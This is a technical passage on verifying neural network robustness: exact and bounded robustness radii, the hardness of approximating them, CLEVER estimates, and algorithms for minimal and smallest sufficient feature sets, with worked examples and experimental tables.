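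The second refinement handles undecided queries. A timeout at a radius doesn't show whether a counterexample exists there, so the search must leave both bounds unchanged. If it had treated a timeout at 0.392 as a counterexample, it would have ended with an upper bound below the true radius. Elsaleh and colleagues change only the next trial. After an undecided midpoint, they try a point a quarter of the way up from the lower bound, then one a quarter of the way down from the upper bound, then an eighth from each end, and so on until the verifier decides a query or the total time runs out. In the example, the trials after 0.392 would be 0.338 and 0.446. Queries near the ends are usually easier because the region near the lower bound is smaller and the region near the upper bound has more room for counterexamples. If the total time runs out, the search returns a wider but still correct interval.

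### How far attacks miss the minimum

In 2017, Carlini and colleagues used this procedure to measure how much closer a counterexample could be than the one an attack found, which attacks alone cannot determine. They trained an MNIST network with 24 neurons in each layer and fewer than 100 hidden neurons in all, which classified 97% of digits correctly. They also trained a second copy adversarially, that is, on the outputs of an attack. For ten images and each of the nine wrong digits, they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, then searched smaller distances to a precision of 0.001 with Reluplex, the early complete verifier of Katz and colleagues. These radii are targeted, meaning each is for one wrong digit, so the 90 searches per setting cover only ten images.

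The table covers the searches that Reluplex finished. The last column is the average of the improvements in individual searches, so it differs from the ratio of the two averages.

| Network and norm | Finished | Attack distance | Minimum distance | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
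| adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

So the attack usually came close, although six searches are too few to conclude anything from the second row, as Carlini and colleagues say. But it sometimes missed by much more than the average. In many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% closer than the attack's result, and on the adversarially trained network the searches for one image of a 9 found counterexamples between 21% and 47% closer. In the worst cases gradient descent had first moved away from the nearest counterexample and settled in a different local minimum. Random restarts hardly helped. The attack did find the true minimum after a small initial step towards it, but one only knows that direction after solving the problem.

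The experiment also gave an early proof that adversarial training works, at least at this scale. Across the 35 L∞ searches that finished for both networks, the average minimum distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack alone would have given a similar factor, but could not have ruled out that the training only made the attack fail.

The L1 searches were slower for two reasons. Reluplex did not support absolute values, so Carlini and colleagues wrote |d| as ReLU(2d) − d, which added a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels. The attack also started further from the input, so the search needed more steps.

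These results come from a tiny network, and the searches that finished may not be typical of those that didn't. For unfinished searches, Carlini and colleagues recorded the last upper bound. Including these bounds lowers the average improvement for the ordinary network in L∞ from 11.6% to 6.0%, but only because those searches stopped early, not because the attack was better there.

Finding exact radii still takes a lot of computation. In a 2026 experiment, Elsaleh and colleagues ran the same kind of search with Marabou on 1,000 MNIST inputs, again to a precision of 0.001. The network, from a VNN-COMP benchmark, had two layers of 256 neurons, several times as many as in 2017. The search reached the required precision within the time limit for 160 inputs, or 185 when later queries could reuse work from earlier ones. Marabou runs on CPUs, so the results may not hold for the fastest GPU verifiers.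 But they suggest that for most inputs, even on a modest network, one should expect the search to give an interval containing the radius, and plan to work with that interval.

### Minimising the distance in one run

Binary search turns an optimisation problem into a series of yes-or-no questions. One can also state the problem directly as finding the closest input with a different prediction.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, do this with a tool named MIPVerify. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and mature commercial solvers exist for such programs. The affine layers of a network are already linear. For a ReLU with input z and output y, where z lies between known limits l < 0 and u > 0, they add a switch a that must be 0 or 1, together with four inequalities:

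y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a is 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = z. If a is 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The switch therefore reproduces the two cases of the ReLU exactly. For the L∞ radius, the program minimises t subject to the constraints that no feature changes by more than t and some other class scores at least as high as the original one.

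The attack in the example shows that the robustness radius is at most 0.5, so the solver only has to search within that distance. Inside this ball, the input of the first ReLU never falls below 0.2, so the ReLU is always active and needs no switch. The second ReLU needs a switch, a. With a = 0, the nearest change of prediction is at t = 0.475, and with a = 1 it would be at 0.525, outside the ball. The solver therefore returns 0.475, whereas binary search would keep halving the interval until stopped.

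Tjeng and colleagues report that MIPVerify found minimum distances two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. Both tools now have successors, so the comparison is out of date, but the reasons for the speed still matter. Tight limits l and u let the program drop the switches of ReLUs that never change phase. MIPVerify first computes these limits by interval arithmetic, and solves linear programs to tighten them only while the phase is undecided.

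The limits also depend on the size of the region. In an experiment on a convolutional MNIST network, Tjeng and colleagues answered robustness queries at ε = 0.1 in 3.5 seconds on average. When they computed the limits over the whole input range instead of the ball, the average rose to 58 seconds, excluding an hour of preparation shared by the queries, and the number of cases the solver explored rose from about 2 to 650. This dependence on region size is the main weakness of direct minimisation. Each query in a binary search covers a ball of known size, but the direct program has to cover everything up to the best known upper bound, so it needs a good attack to keep that bound low. With a good attack, it works better than binary search on small networks when the exact value matters. It handles L1 as easily as L∞, but L2 requires a solver that accepts quadratic terms. On larger networks, binary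 search works better because any verifier can answer its queries, including the GPU tools that now lead the competitions.

Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, take a geometric route. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions with flat walls, and inside each region it computes one linear function. Crossing a wall normally flips exactly one ReLU. Their algorithm, GeoCert, starts in the region that contains x and works outwards:

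1. Compute the distance from x to each wall of the region and put the walls in a queue, nearest first.
2. Take the nearest wall from the queue. If the prediction changes there, its distance is the exact radius, and the search ends.
3. Otherwise, enter the region behind the wall, add that region's walls to the queue and repeat step 2.

In the example, the nearest wall is at distance 0.05, where x1 + x3 reaches 1 and the ReLU in score B becomes active. The prediction doesn't change there, so GeoCert enters the region behind it and finds a decision boundary at 0.525. The next wall in the queue is the decision boundary of the first region, at 0.475. No unexplored wall is closer, so the robustness radius is 0.475.

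Each wall taken from the queue is at least as far from x as the one before. The algorithm has already explored everything closer to x than that wall, so the wall's distance is a certified lower bound on the robustness radius. One can stop at any time and keep the latest bound. Jordan and colleagues say that integer programs give no such series of improving bounds. That is fair for repeated yes-or-no queries, but a solver that minimises the distance directly normally keeps a lower bound on the optimum too.

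GeoCert is hard to scale because a ball in 784 dimensions can touch an enormous number of regions, and each region can have as many walls as the network has ReLUs. Each wall may require solving a linear program, or a quadratic program for L2. An attack helps here too, because GeoCert can discard any wall farther away than the adversarial example the attack finds, often with a quick test that avoids the linear program. The method suits small networks on which few ReLUs change phase before the prediction changes. It is also useful when an L2 radius matters, since many verifiers accept only boxes. Jordan and colleagues report tighter lower bounds than earlier methods under moderate time limits.

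### A search that needs only a limit on the slope

MIPVerify and GeoCert both need the network's weights. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that needs only the network's outputs and a Lipschitz constant for each class, which limits how much the class's output can change per unit of distance. The paper calls ε* the maximum safe radius.

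A Lipschitz constant already gives a certified lower bound. In the example each score changes by at most 2 per unit of L∞ distance, because each depends on two features with weight 1. The margin can therefore shrink by at most 4 per unit, and the prediction is safe up to 0.95/4 = 0.2375. A constant for the margin as a whole does much better. Wherever one looks, the margin changes by at most 2 per unit, since x1 cancels when both ReLUs are active, and 0.95/2 is exactly the radius. (Such luck is rare. It requires the margin to fall at its steepest rate all the way to the boundary.)

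To improve on this first bound, the method covers the ball with a grid of spacing τ and looks for the nearest grid point with a different prediction. It treats the search as a cooperative game in which one player picks a group of pixels and the other changes one pixel value in the group by τ, aiming for a counterexample as close as possible to the original. Random play-outs, as used in game-playing programs, give upper bounds. A systematic search gives the lower bound by always extending the image with the smallest sum of its distance from the original and the further distance that the Lipschitz constants guarantee.

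The grid only says something about the inputs between its points if the spacing is small enough. Wu and colleagues prove that the nearest counterexample on the grid overestimates the radius by at most half the diagonal of a grid cell, provided that

cell diagonal ≤ 2 × margin / (sum of the two Lipschitz constants)

at every grid point. The condition is much harder to meet than it looks. If the grid contains any counterexample, then somewhere two neighbouring grid points have different predictions. They differ by τ in a single feature, so the margin at the point that keeps the original prediction is at most τ times the sum of the constants. The condition therefore allows a diagonal of at most 2τ. For a 784-pixel image in L2 the diagonal is 28τ, whatever τ is. So in that setting the theorem never applies once the grid contains a counterexample, which is just when one would want to use it.

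In practice, the search also bounded the radius only loosely. For one MNIST image, a few rounds left the L2 radius between 0.012 and 2.84, bounds that differ by a factor of more than 200. Each further round of the lower-bound search took minutes at first and hours later. The game can still be useful when a network contains layers that no verifier supports, or when its weights are secret but someone supplies a trustworthy Lipschitz constant. If a verifier can be run on the network, binary search is better.

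### Why even a rough answer is hard

The first section showed that one robustness query is NP-complete, which makes the exact radius hard to compute. No fast algorithm can even approximate the radius within a factor of two or ten for networks in general, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast algorithm.

The query built from the hardness proof shows why. Starting from the input whose features are all ½, class B reaches class A's constant score of v/2 at distance ½ if the formula has a solution, and nowhere in [0, 1] if it has none. Now let the features leave that range, but clip them to [0, 1] before computing class B's score, which takes two ReLUs per feature: ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). Then add a class C with the score

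v/2 + (x1 − ½) − K

Class C ties with class A when x1 has increased by K. The radius is therefore ½ if the formula has a solution and K if it has none. With K = 100, an algorithm that is always right to within a factor of ten would return at most 5 in the first case and at least 10 in the second, so it would solve 3-SAT. A large enough K rules out any other factor in the same way.

Weng and colleagues proved a result of this kind for the L1 norm in 2018, and Jordan and colleagues mention it alongside the NP-completeness of the exact problem. So if NP-complete problems are as hard as they seem, no fast incomplete verifier can be guaranteed to certify even a tenth of the radius on every network. Liu and colleagues measured the 44% minimum on one small trained network, and a user can't count on it for another. A wide gap between attack and certificate doesn't necessarily mean that either tool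 is bad.

### CLEVER: an estimate without a guarantee

For networks far too large for a complete verifier, the certified lower bound may be close to zero, and the quality of the attack's upper bound is unknown. In 2018 Weng and colleagues proposed a score called CLEVER for such networks. Like the Lipschitz bound above, it starts from the rule that a prediction is safe within a radius equal to its margin divided by the margin's steepest slope. Jordan and colleagues note that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, and that safe overestimates of it give valid but possibly loose bounds. CLEVER instead estimates the steepest slope by sampling. It computes the gradient at many random points around the input, keeps the largest values, and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to extrapolate from them to the maximum over the whole ball.

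This works perfectly in the running example, where the gradients give a slope of 2 at nearly every point near the input and the score comes out at 0.475. In general, though, a steep part of the ball may be so small that no sample falls into it. The estimated slope is then too low and the score too high, which is dangerous because the network can seem more robust than it is.

Ian Goodfellow, co-inventor of the fast gradient method, objected in 2018 that an estimated lower bound is not a lower bound, and that CLEVER fails, as attacks do, under gradient masking, when a network's gradients carry no useful information about its behaviour. Suppose the example network first rounds every input to the nearest multiple of 0.1. Its scores are then constant within small cells and jump between them, so the gradient is zero at practically every sampled point. CLEVER would estimate a slope of zero and report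 the largest radius it considers. But rounding leaves (0.3, 0.4, 0.1) unchanged, and the network still assigns it to class B.

Weng and colleagues replied with an extension for such networks, which replaces the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. In the example, one could leave the rounding out, which restores the slope of 2 and the score of 0.475. The extension handles masking that the user knows about and can approximate, but the more basic objection remains because the result is still an estimate.

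Liu and colleagues tried CLEVER on two of their MNIST networks. Its scores separated correctly classified inputs from misclassified and adversarial ones less clearly than the radii from ERAN did. A CLEVER score should therefore not serve as either bound in the search. It is reasonable to use the score to choose the first trial radius, because a bad guess there wastes one query and cannot make the result wrong.

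## Extracting a minimal sufficient feature set

The second task is to find a minimal sufficient feature set at a given ε. Below, freed features range over all of [0, 1] unless a value of ε is given, and the verifier is sound and complete, so every query returns "robust" or "counterexample".

### The deletion algorithm

The standard method tries to free the features one after another:

1. Start with all features fixed.
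2. Take the next feature in the traversal order. Ask the verifier whether the prediction stays the same when this feature is free along with all those freed so far.
3. If the answer is "robust", leave the feature free. If it is "counterexample", fix the feature again for good.
4. Stop after the last feature. The features that are still fixed are the result.

In the running example, the result depends on the order:

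| Order | Feature tried | Held fixed | Answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | x1 | x2, x3 | robust | x1 free |
| | x2 | x3 | counterexample (0, 0, 0.1) | x2 fixed |
| | x3 | x2 | robust | x3 free |
| 2, 1, 3 | x2 | x1, x3 | robust | x2 free |
| | x1 | x3 | counterexample (0, 0, 0.1) | x1 fixed |
| | x3 | x1 | counterexample (0.8, 0, 1) | x3 fixed |

The first run returns {x2} and the second returns {x1, x3}.

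The result is sufficient because the algorithm frees a feature only after the verifier has proved that the prediction holds without it. The result is also minimal. For any feature i in the final set S, the verifier found a counterexample when the algorithm tried to free i and held only some set T fixed, so T is insufficient. The algorithm only freed features after that, so S without i is a subset of T. By monotonicity, any subset of an insufficient set is insufficient, so i cannot be dropped from S. A single pass is therefore enough. Without monotonicity, a feature that had to stay fixed early on might become unnecessary later, and the algorithm would have to try it again.

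The counterexamples are worth saving. The one found for feature i changes i and no other features except ones that are free at the end, so it still shows why i cannot also be freed.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, model the procedure on a deletion algorithm that Chinneck and Dravnieks published in 1991 for linear programs with no solution. That algorithm removes constraints one at a time, and puts one back only if the program becomes solvable without it. The remaining constraints form a minimal set that has no solution. Extracting a minimal sufficient feature set is the same problem. A counterexample is a solution to the constraints in a robustness query, and fixing a feature adds the constraint that it equals its original value. A sufficient set is a set of these added constraints that leaves the query with no solution.

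The algorithm makes one query per feature, regardless of how small the final set is. If the verifier can't decide a query, the algorithm must keep that feature fixed, so the final set is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

### How far a minimal set can be from the smallest

As the first section showed, {x2} and {x1, x3} are both minimal, but only {x2} is smallest. Four of the six possible orders lead to {x2}, and the two that start with x2 lead to {x1, x3}. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) contains a toy network with the same pattern, where one minimal set has two features and the third feature is sufficient by itself.

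The gap in size between a minimal sufficient set and the smallest one can be as large as the number of features allows. For example, an image classifier's prediction might hold as long as either one particular pixel or all the other 783 pixels keep their values. If the deletion algorithm tries that one pixel first, it frees it and then has to keep all the others.

The algorithm can return any minimal sufficient set, depending on the order in which it tries the features. If it first tries all the features outside a given minimal set, it frees each of them, because the features still fixed include that sufficient set. It then cannot free any of the remaining features, because the set is minimal. Finding a smallest set therefore means finding an order that produces one. Heuristics for choosing the order can help but do not guarantee a smallest set.

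### Sets of features that can change the prediction

A guarantee requires information that the deletion algorithm doesn't use. The counterexample (0, 0, 0.1) changes the prediction by changing only x1 and x2. Every sufficient set must therefore contain x1 or x2, since otherwise both would be free to change.

A set of features is contrastive if the prediction can change when those features are free and all others are fixed. A set is therefore contrastive exactly when the remaining features form an insufficient set. The insufficient sets in the example are the empty set, {x1} and {x3}, so the contrastive sets are {x1, x2, x3}, {x2, x3} and {x1, x2}, of which the last two are minimal.

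A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them. The minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive sets. In the example, the minimal contrastive sets are {x1, x2} and {x2, x3}. Their minimal hitting sets are {x2} and {x1, x3}, so these are the only minimal sufficient sets.

If S shares no feature with some contrastive set, all the features in that set are free to vary, so the prediction can change and S is insufficient. Conversely, if S is insufficient, the features outside S form a contrastive set, which shares no feature with S. The sufficient sets are therefore the hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets. Huang and Marques-Silva prove this for every norm and every ε. They also prove that the minimal contrastive sets are the minimal hitting sets of the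 minimal sufficient sets. They attribute the original result to Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosing faulty systems.

This duality gives a quick way to check whether a minimal set is also the smallest possible. If changing one feature alone can change the prediction, that feature belongs to every sufficient set. More generally, if the counterexamples found so far include k contrastive sets, no two of which share a feature, every sufficient set needs at least k features. A minimal set with exactly k features is therefore as small as possible, and no further search is needed.

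One can also look for a minimal contrastive set directly by running the deletion algorithm in reverse. All features start free. The algorithm fixes them one at a time, and frees a feature again if fixing it leaves no counterexample. With the order 1, 2, 3, it keeps x1 fixed, frees x2 and x3 again, and returns {x2, x3}.

### Searching for a smallest set

It would be possible to list all minimal contrastive sets and compute their smallest hitting set, but there can be exponentially many of them. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, use an algorithm that collects only as many as it needs:

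1. Start with an empty collection.
2. Compute a smallest set H that hits every set in the collection.
3. Ask the verifier whether H is sufficient. If the answer is "robust", stop and return H.
4. Otherwise, add the set of features that the counterexample changes to the collection, and go back to step 2.

Every sufficient set hits all contrastive sets, including those collected so far. H is a smallest set that hits the collected ones, so no sufficient set is smaller than H. The algorithm eventually stops because each new contrastive set shares no feature with the current H, so the same H never recurs.

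In the example, the first H is the empty set. Suppose the verifier returns (0, 0, 0.1), which adds {x1, x2} to the collection. Both {x1} and {x2} hit this set. If the algorithm tries {x1}, the verifier may return (0.8, 0, 1), which adds {x2, x3}. The only single feature that hits both sets is x2, and the verifier confirms on the third query that {x2} is sufficient.

If the first counterexample is (0, 0, 1), it is less informative. It changes all three features, so it only shows that at least one of them must be fixed. This is a serious problem on large inputs, because nothing makes a verifier keep free features at their original values, and a counterexample that changes hundreds of them only shows that at least one of those hundreds must be fixed.

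La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) applied the hitting-set algorithm to text classifiers in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*. The features are words, each represented by a vector, and a freed word can take any value in a box around its k nearest neighbours. The algorithm often failed to finish when the boxes were large, so they added an adversarial attack that looks for batches of counterexamples with few changed words. These counterexamples save verifier calls and give smaller contrastive sets, which narrow the search faster.

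They also tried another algorithm, which looks for the largest set of words that can be free at the same time. It branches on whether to free each word and abandons branches that cannot lead to a better result. Given a weight for each word, both algorithms can minimise the total weight instead of the number of words. They found optimal explanations for texts of up to 100 words.

Whether a smallest set is worth the effort depends on how much smaller it is than a minimal one. Ignatiev and colleagues compared the two kinds of set on twelve tabular datasets, using networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons and a mixed-integer programming solver as the verifier. The table gives averages per input for four of the datasets.

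| Dataset | Features | Minimal set | Smallest set | Time, minimal | Time, smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| glass | 9 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 0.15 s | 0.29 s |
| cleve | 13 | 8.6 | 7.9 | 0.32 s | 5.14 s |
| voting | 16 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 0.13 s | 0.25 s |
| hepatitis | 19 | 11.4 | 9.4 | 0.06 s | 2.89 s |

The search for smallest sets finished within 30 minutes for every input on nine datasets. On these, the smallest sets were 2% to 24% smaller than the minimal ones and took roughly 2 to 50 times as long to find. One of the other three datasets had only 14 features. For images of handwritten digits, with networks that only distinguished two digits, a minimal set took 53 seconds to find on average and contained 64% of the pixels. The search for a smallest set did not finish within an hour for any of these images.

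Ignatiev and colleagues conclude that the advantage of smallest sets is questionable. That seems right for these networks, but the results cannot show how large the gap is on images because no smallest set was available for comparison.

If the search runs out of time, the size of the latest H is still a lower bound on the size of the smallest sufficient set, and the deletion algorithm gives an upper bound. One can then report an interval, as with the radius.

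### Why the smallest set is harder to find

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, study both problems for ReLU networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1. Checking whether a given set is sufficient is coNP-complete. In a coNP problem, every "no" answer has a short certificate, which here is a counterexample.

Deciding whether there is a sufficient set of at most k features is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Even checking a proposed set is hard, because it requires proving that no counterexample exists. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if a machine could answer any NP question instantly. These problems typically ask whether some choice works against every possible response. Here the choice is a set of features to fix, and the responses are the values the freed features can take.

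Faster verifiers will help more with finding minimal sets than with finding smallest ones. If each query took no time, the deletion algorithm would return a minimal set immediately, after n queries. Finding a smallest set could still be infeasible. Testing every set of 10 pixels in a 784-pixel image would take about 2 × 10²² queries. An efficient algorithm that always found a smallest set with a polynomial number of queries would show that Σ₂ᵖ is no harder than a class that most complexity theorists believe to be strictly smaller.

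Checking whether a set is sufficient and choosing which sets to check are separate difficulties, and simpler models may have only one of them. Barceló and colleagues also consider free binary decision diagrams, a generalisation of decision trees. Checking a set is easy for these diagrams, but finding a smallest sufficient set is NP-complete. For a perceptron, a single weighted sum with a threshold, both tasks are easy.

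Choosing which features to keep also becomes easy if the same set must work for every input. A set is globally sufficient if, for any input, fixing its features at that input's values determines the prediction. According to *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), there is only one smallest globally sufficient set, and a deletion algorithm finds it with a linear number of checks. This lowers the complexity of the problem to coNP-complete for ReLU networks.

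This is because if two sets S and T are globally sufficient, so is the set of features they share. Take two inputs that agree on the shared features, and build a third that agrees with the first on S and with the second on T. The third input must have the same prediction as the first because S is sufficient, and the same prediction as the second because T is sufficient, so all three predictions match. Globally sufficient sets tend to be large, since they must contain every feature that can affect the prediction at any input. In the example, the set must contain all three features, although x2 alone is sufficient at (0.8, 0.9, 0.1).

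### Additive networks

A neural additive model processes each feature in a small network of its own and adds up the results:

score = b + f₁(x1) + f₂(x2) + … + fₙ(xn)

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows that a smallest sufficient set is much easier to find for neural additive models. With two classes, such a model predicts the first class when its score is positive.

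Let dᵢ be the most that feature i can lower the score when it is free. In L∞ the features move independently, so the worst score with a given set of free features is the original score minus the sum of their drops dᵢ. The set of fixed features is sufficient if this worst score is positive. Freeing the features with the smallest drops first frees as many as possible.

Suppose the original score is 1 and the four drops are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. Freeing the first three features lowers the score by 0.9, so fixing the fourth is enough. If the deletion algorithm starts with the fourth feature and works backwards, it frees the features with drops 0.6 and 0.3 and fixes the other two. That set is minimal, because freeing either of them would push the score below zero, but it is twice as large as necessary.

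The drops themselves come from a verifier. For each feature, a binary search narrows down the minimum of fᵢ, and it can stop as soon as the intervals for different features no longer overlap, because only their order matters. These queries involve networks with a single input and can run in parallel. A second binary search then finds how many features from the start of the sorted list can be free at once, which takes about log₂ n queries on the full model. (The printed pseudo-code for this step presents the start of the list as the explanation. For the procedure to work, those have to be the freed features, and the explanation is the rest.)

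This second search fails in an arbitrary order because the algorithm may still be able to free some features that come after the first one it has to keep. In the sorted order, if one feature cannot be freed, neither can any later one. Bassan and colleagues give a different reason, that an insufficient set may become sufficient at several points, but monotonicity rules this out because each set in the search contains the next.

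The method was tested with α,β-CROWN on three tabular datasets and compared with the deletion algorithm, which tried removing features one at a time, starting with those that influenced the prediction least. On breast cancer data, the method's sets averaged 4.0 features and took 36 seconds to find, compared with 16.3 features and 637 seconds for the deletion algorithm. On credit data, both produced sets of about 3.8 features, but the new method took a third of the time. On home-loan data, the new method's sets were smaller, at 5.6 features instead of 9.5, but took longer to find, at 318 seconds instead of 250.

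Replacing each verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples was far faster, but the verifier could confirm only 31% of the resulting sets on the credit data and 25% on the home-loan data.

These advantages apply only to networks that are additive from the start. The running example is not, because x1 and x2 share a ReLU, so how much x2 can lower the margin depends on the value of x1. By contrast, according to Bassan and colleagues, monotonic networks, whose output can only rise as an input rises, make sufficiency easier to check, but finding a smallest set remains hard.

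### From prime implicants to verifier queries

The concept of a minimal sufficient set comes from logic. An implicant of a true-or-false formula is an assignment of values to some of its variables that makes the formula true whatever values the remaining variables take. An implicant is prime if removing any of its assignments would mean the formula is no longer guaranteed to be true. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, applied this idea to individual predictions and called the results prime-implicant explanations.

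One example is a classifier for university admissions with four yes-or-no features: work experience, a first application, a passed entrance exam and good grades. It admits an applicant who has all four. Checking all 16 possible combinations of features gives three minimal sufficient sets for this decision: work experience and good grades; a first application, a passed exam and work experience; and a first application, a passed exam and good grades.

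Shih and colleagues first convert the classifier into a decision diagram, a flowchart that tests one feature at a time, because explanations are easy to compute from one. The conversion is the hard part. For a naive Bayes classifier with n yes-or-no features, their bound on the diagram's size grows like 2 to the power n/2, which is manageable for 16 features but not for 784.

Darwiche and Hirth introduced the term "sufficient reason" for these explanations in 2020. Others, including Ignatiev and colleagues, use "abductive explanation" to mean much the same thing. Barceló and colleagues, however, call any sufficient set a sufficient reason, even if it is not minimal.

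Ignatiev and colleagues avoided the conversion by encoding the network as constraints and using a solver to answer each query. They compared their results with those of Shih and colleagues on one US Congress member's record of 16 votes. The explanations for a Bayesian network needed 9 votes, whereas those for four neural networks needed between 3 and 5. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that neural networks may generalise better. But the classifiers are different, and a short explanation could equally mean that a network ignores most of the votes.

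All this work let the freed features take any value, which Bassan and colleagues called the classic setting in 2025. La Malfa and colleagues limited the range of those values, because with unlimited changes most explanations of their text classifiers would have contained every word. They also used the neural network verifiers Marabou and Neurify instead of general solvers. Huang and Marques-Silva then showed that any robustness tool can be used to extract a minimal sufficient feature set for any type of classifier, if the tool can hold features fixed, reports only genuine counterexamples and always finds one if one exists.

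They tested this with Marabou on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, and computed minimal sets at ε = 0.05 and 0.1. Earlier methods had handled networks with only about 20 ReLUs. Part of the improvement comes from letting the freed features move only a short distance, which makes the queries easier. Queries at 0.1 did take longer than those at 0.05. The networks also have only five input features, so each set took only five queries.

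### Every fixed set has its own radius

Limiting the range of the free features connects this task to computing robustness radii. The radius of a set S of fixed features is how far the other features can move before the prediction can change. The robustness radius is the radius when S is empty. The search from the previous section finds the radius of any S if the verifier holds the features in S at their original values.

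With x1 fixed at 0.8 in the example, score A is x2 + 0.05 and can fall to 0.95 − ε. Score B can rise to ε − 0.1 once ε exceeds 0.1. The two meet at ε = 0.525, which is the radius of {x1}. The other sets follow in the same way:

| Fixed set | Radius |
|---|---|
| none | 0.475 |
| {x3} | 0.475 |
| {x1} | 0.525 |
| {x2}, {x1, x3} and all larger sets | no limit within [0, 1] |

Fixing more features can never reduce the radius, but it doesn't always increase the radius. For example, fixing x3 leaves the radius unchanged because the nearest counterexample has the same x3 value as the original input.

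A set is sufficient at a given ε exactly when its radius is larger than ε. The feature-set task can therefore be restated as finding a minimal set whose radius exceeds ε, and the table gives the answer for every ε:

- below 0.475, the empty set is sufficient;
- from 0.475 up to 0.525, the minimal sets are {x1} and {x2};
- from 0.525 upwards, they are {x2} and {x1, x3}.

So {x1} is a correct explanation at ε = 0.5, although it fails over the whole domain. Huang and Marques-Silva give a similar example with three features that can take any real value. All three must be fixed if changes are unlimited, but fixing one is enough if changes stay within an L1 distance of 1. For real classifiers, the size of the explanation can change abruptly with ε. La Malfa and colleagues let each number that represents a word vary by up to ε, and found that at ε = 0.1 the smallest explanation of a ten-word film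 review was the entire review.

An explanation is incomplete without its ε. Computing the radius of the set as well is often worthwhile and takes only a few more queries. At ε = 0.5, the deletion algorithm may return {x1} or {x2}. Both have one feature, but their radii show that {x1} stops being sufficient at 0.525, whereas {x2} is sufficient over the whole input range.

The number of minimal sets can fall as ε grows, although Huang and Marques-Silva state that it never decreases. An example in their own paper has two features, both equal to 1. At ε = 0.5 the prediction changes only if both features move, so fixing either one is enough, and there are two minimal sets. At ε = 1 each feature can change the prediction by itself, so both must be fixed, and there is only one minimal set. They do prove that every contrastive set remains contrastive as ε grows, so a counterexample found at one ε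 can be reused at any larger one.

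## Choosing the order and testing features in groups

A good traversal order helps the deletion algorithm find a small set. The algorithm can also test features in groups, which can save many queries but sometimes takes more than testing them one at a time.

### Ranking the features

In additive networks, freeing features in order of how much margin they use up, starting with the least, gives a smallest sufficient set. In other networks the features interact, so a ranking that scores each feature by itself is only a heuristic. Three systems compute such rankings in different ways.

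VeriX changes one feature at a time, runs the network, and records how far the predicted class's score falls. It then tries the features from the smallest fall to the largest. To change a feature, VeriX either sets it to 0 (deletion) or replaces it with its maximum value minus its current value (reversal). Wu and colleagues used reversal for handwritten digits because most background pixels are already 0, so deletion would not change them.

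This ranking does not depend on ε. Deletion changes a bright pixel much more than a dark one, but the query lets both vary by the same amount. VeriX+ therefore varies one feature at a time by up to ε, keeps the others fixed, and uses bound propagation to compute a lower bound on the predicted class's score. It tries the features with the highest bounds first.

FaVeX does the same with a lower bound on the margin. The table shows all three calculations for the running example, where features range over [0, 1] and VeriX+ and FaVeX use linear bounds.

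| Feature | VeriX: fall in score A after deletion | VeriX+: lower bound on score A | FaVeX: lower bound on margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| x2 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| x3 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

All three rankings put x2 last, so the deletion algorithm returns the smallest set, {x2}. x3 can reduce the margin as much as x1 can, by raising score B to 0.8, but VeriX and VeriX+ treat x3 as harmless because score A does not depend on it.

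Ignoring the other classes when ordering features can lead to a larger sufficient set. Suppose an additive network has a margin of 1. One feature can raise the rival's score by 0.9, and two others can each lower the predicted class's score by 0.3. VeriX+ frees the first feature and then has to fix the other two, whereas FaVeX frees those two and fixes only the first.

### How much the order matters

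In Wu and colleagues' original VeriX experiments, the ranking reduced set size far more on digits than on traffic signs. On MNIST at ε = 0.05, sets averaged 181 pixels with the ranking and 294 with random orders. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, the averages at ε = 0.005 were 357 and 384.

The VeriX paper also compares its method with Anchors, which is faster but selects image segments without proving that they are sufficient for the prediction. For the digits, Anchors explanations averaged 495 pixels and took 13 seconds to compute, compared with 175 seconds for VeriX. When each Anchors explanation was combined with 1,000 other images from the same dataset, the prediction stayed the same across all 1,000 for only 37 of 100 digits and 15 of 100 traffic signs.

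Switching from VeriX's ranking to the one in VeriX+ made the sets about 37% smaller on two traffic-sign networks, 17% and 21% smaller on two CIFAR-10 networks, and only 4% to 5% smaller on two MNIST networks. Wu and colleagues suspect that the MNIST sets were already close to the smallest possible. That can't be true of all MNIST networks, because De Palma and colleagues found a 21% reduction on another MNIST network.

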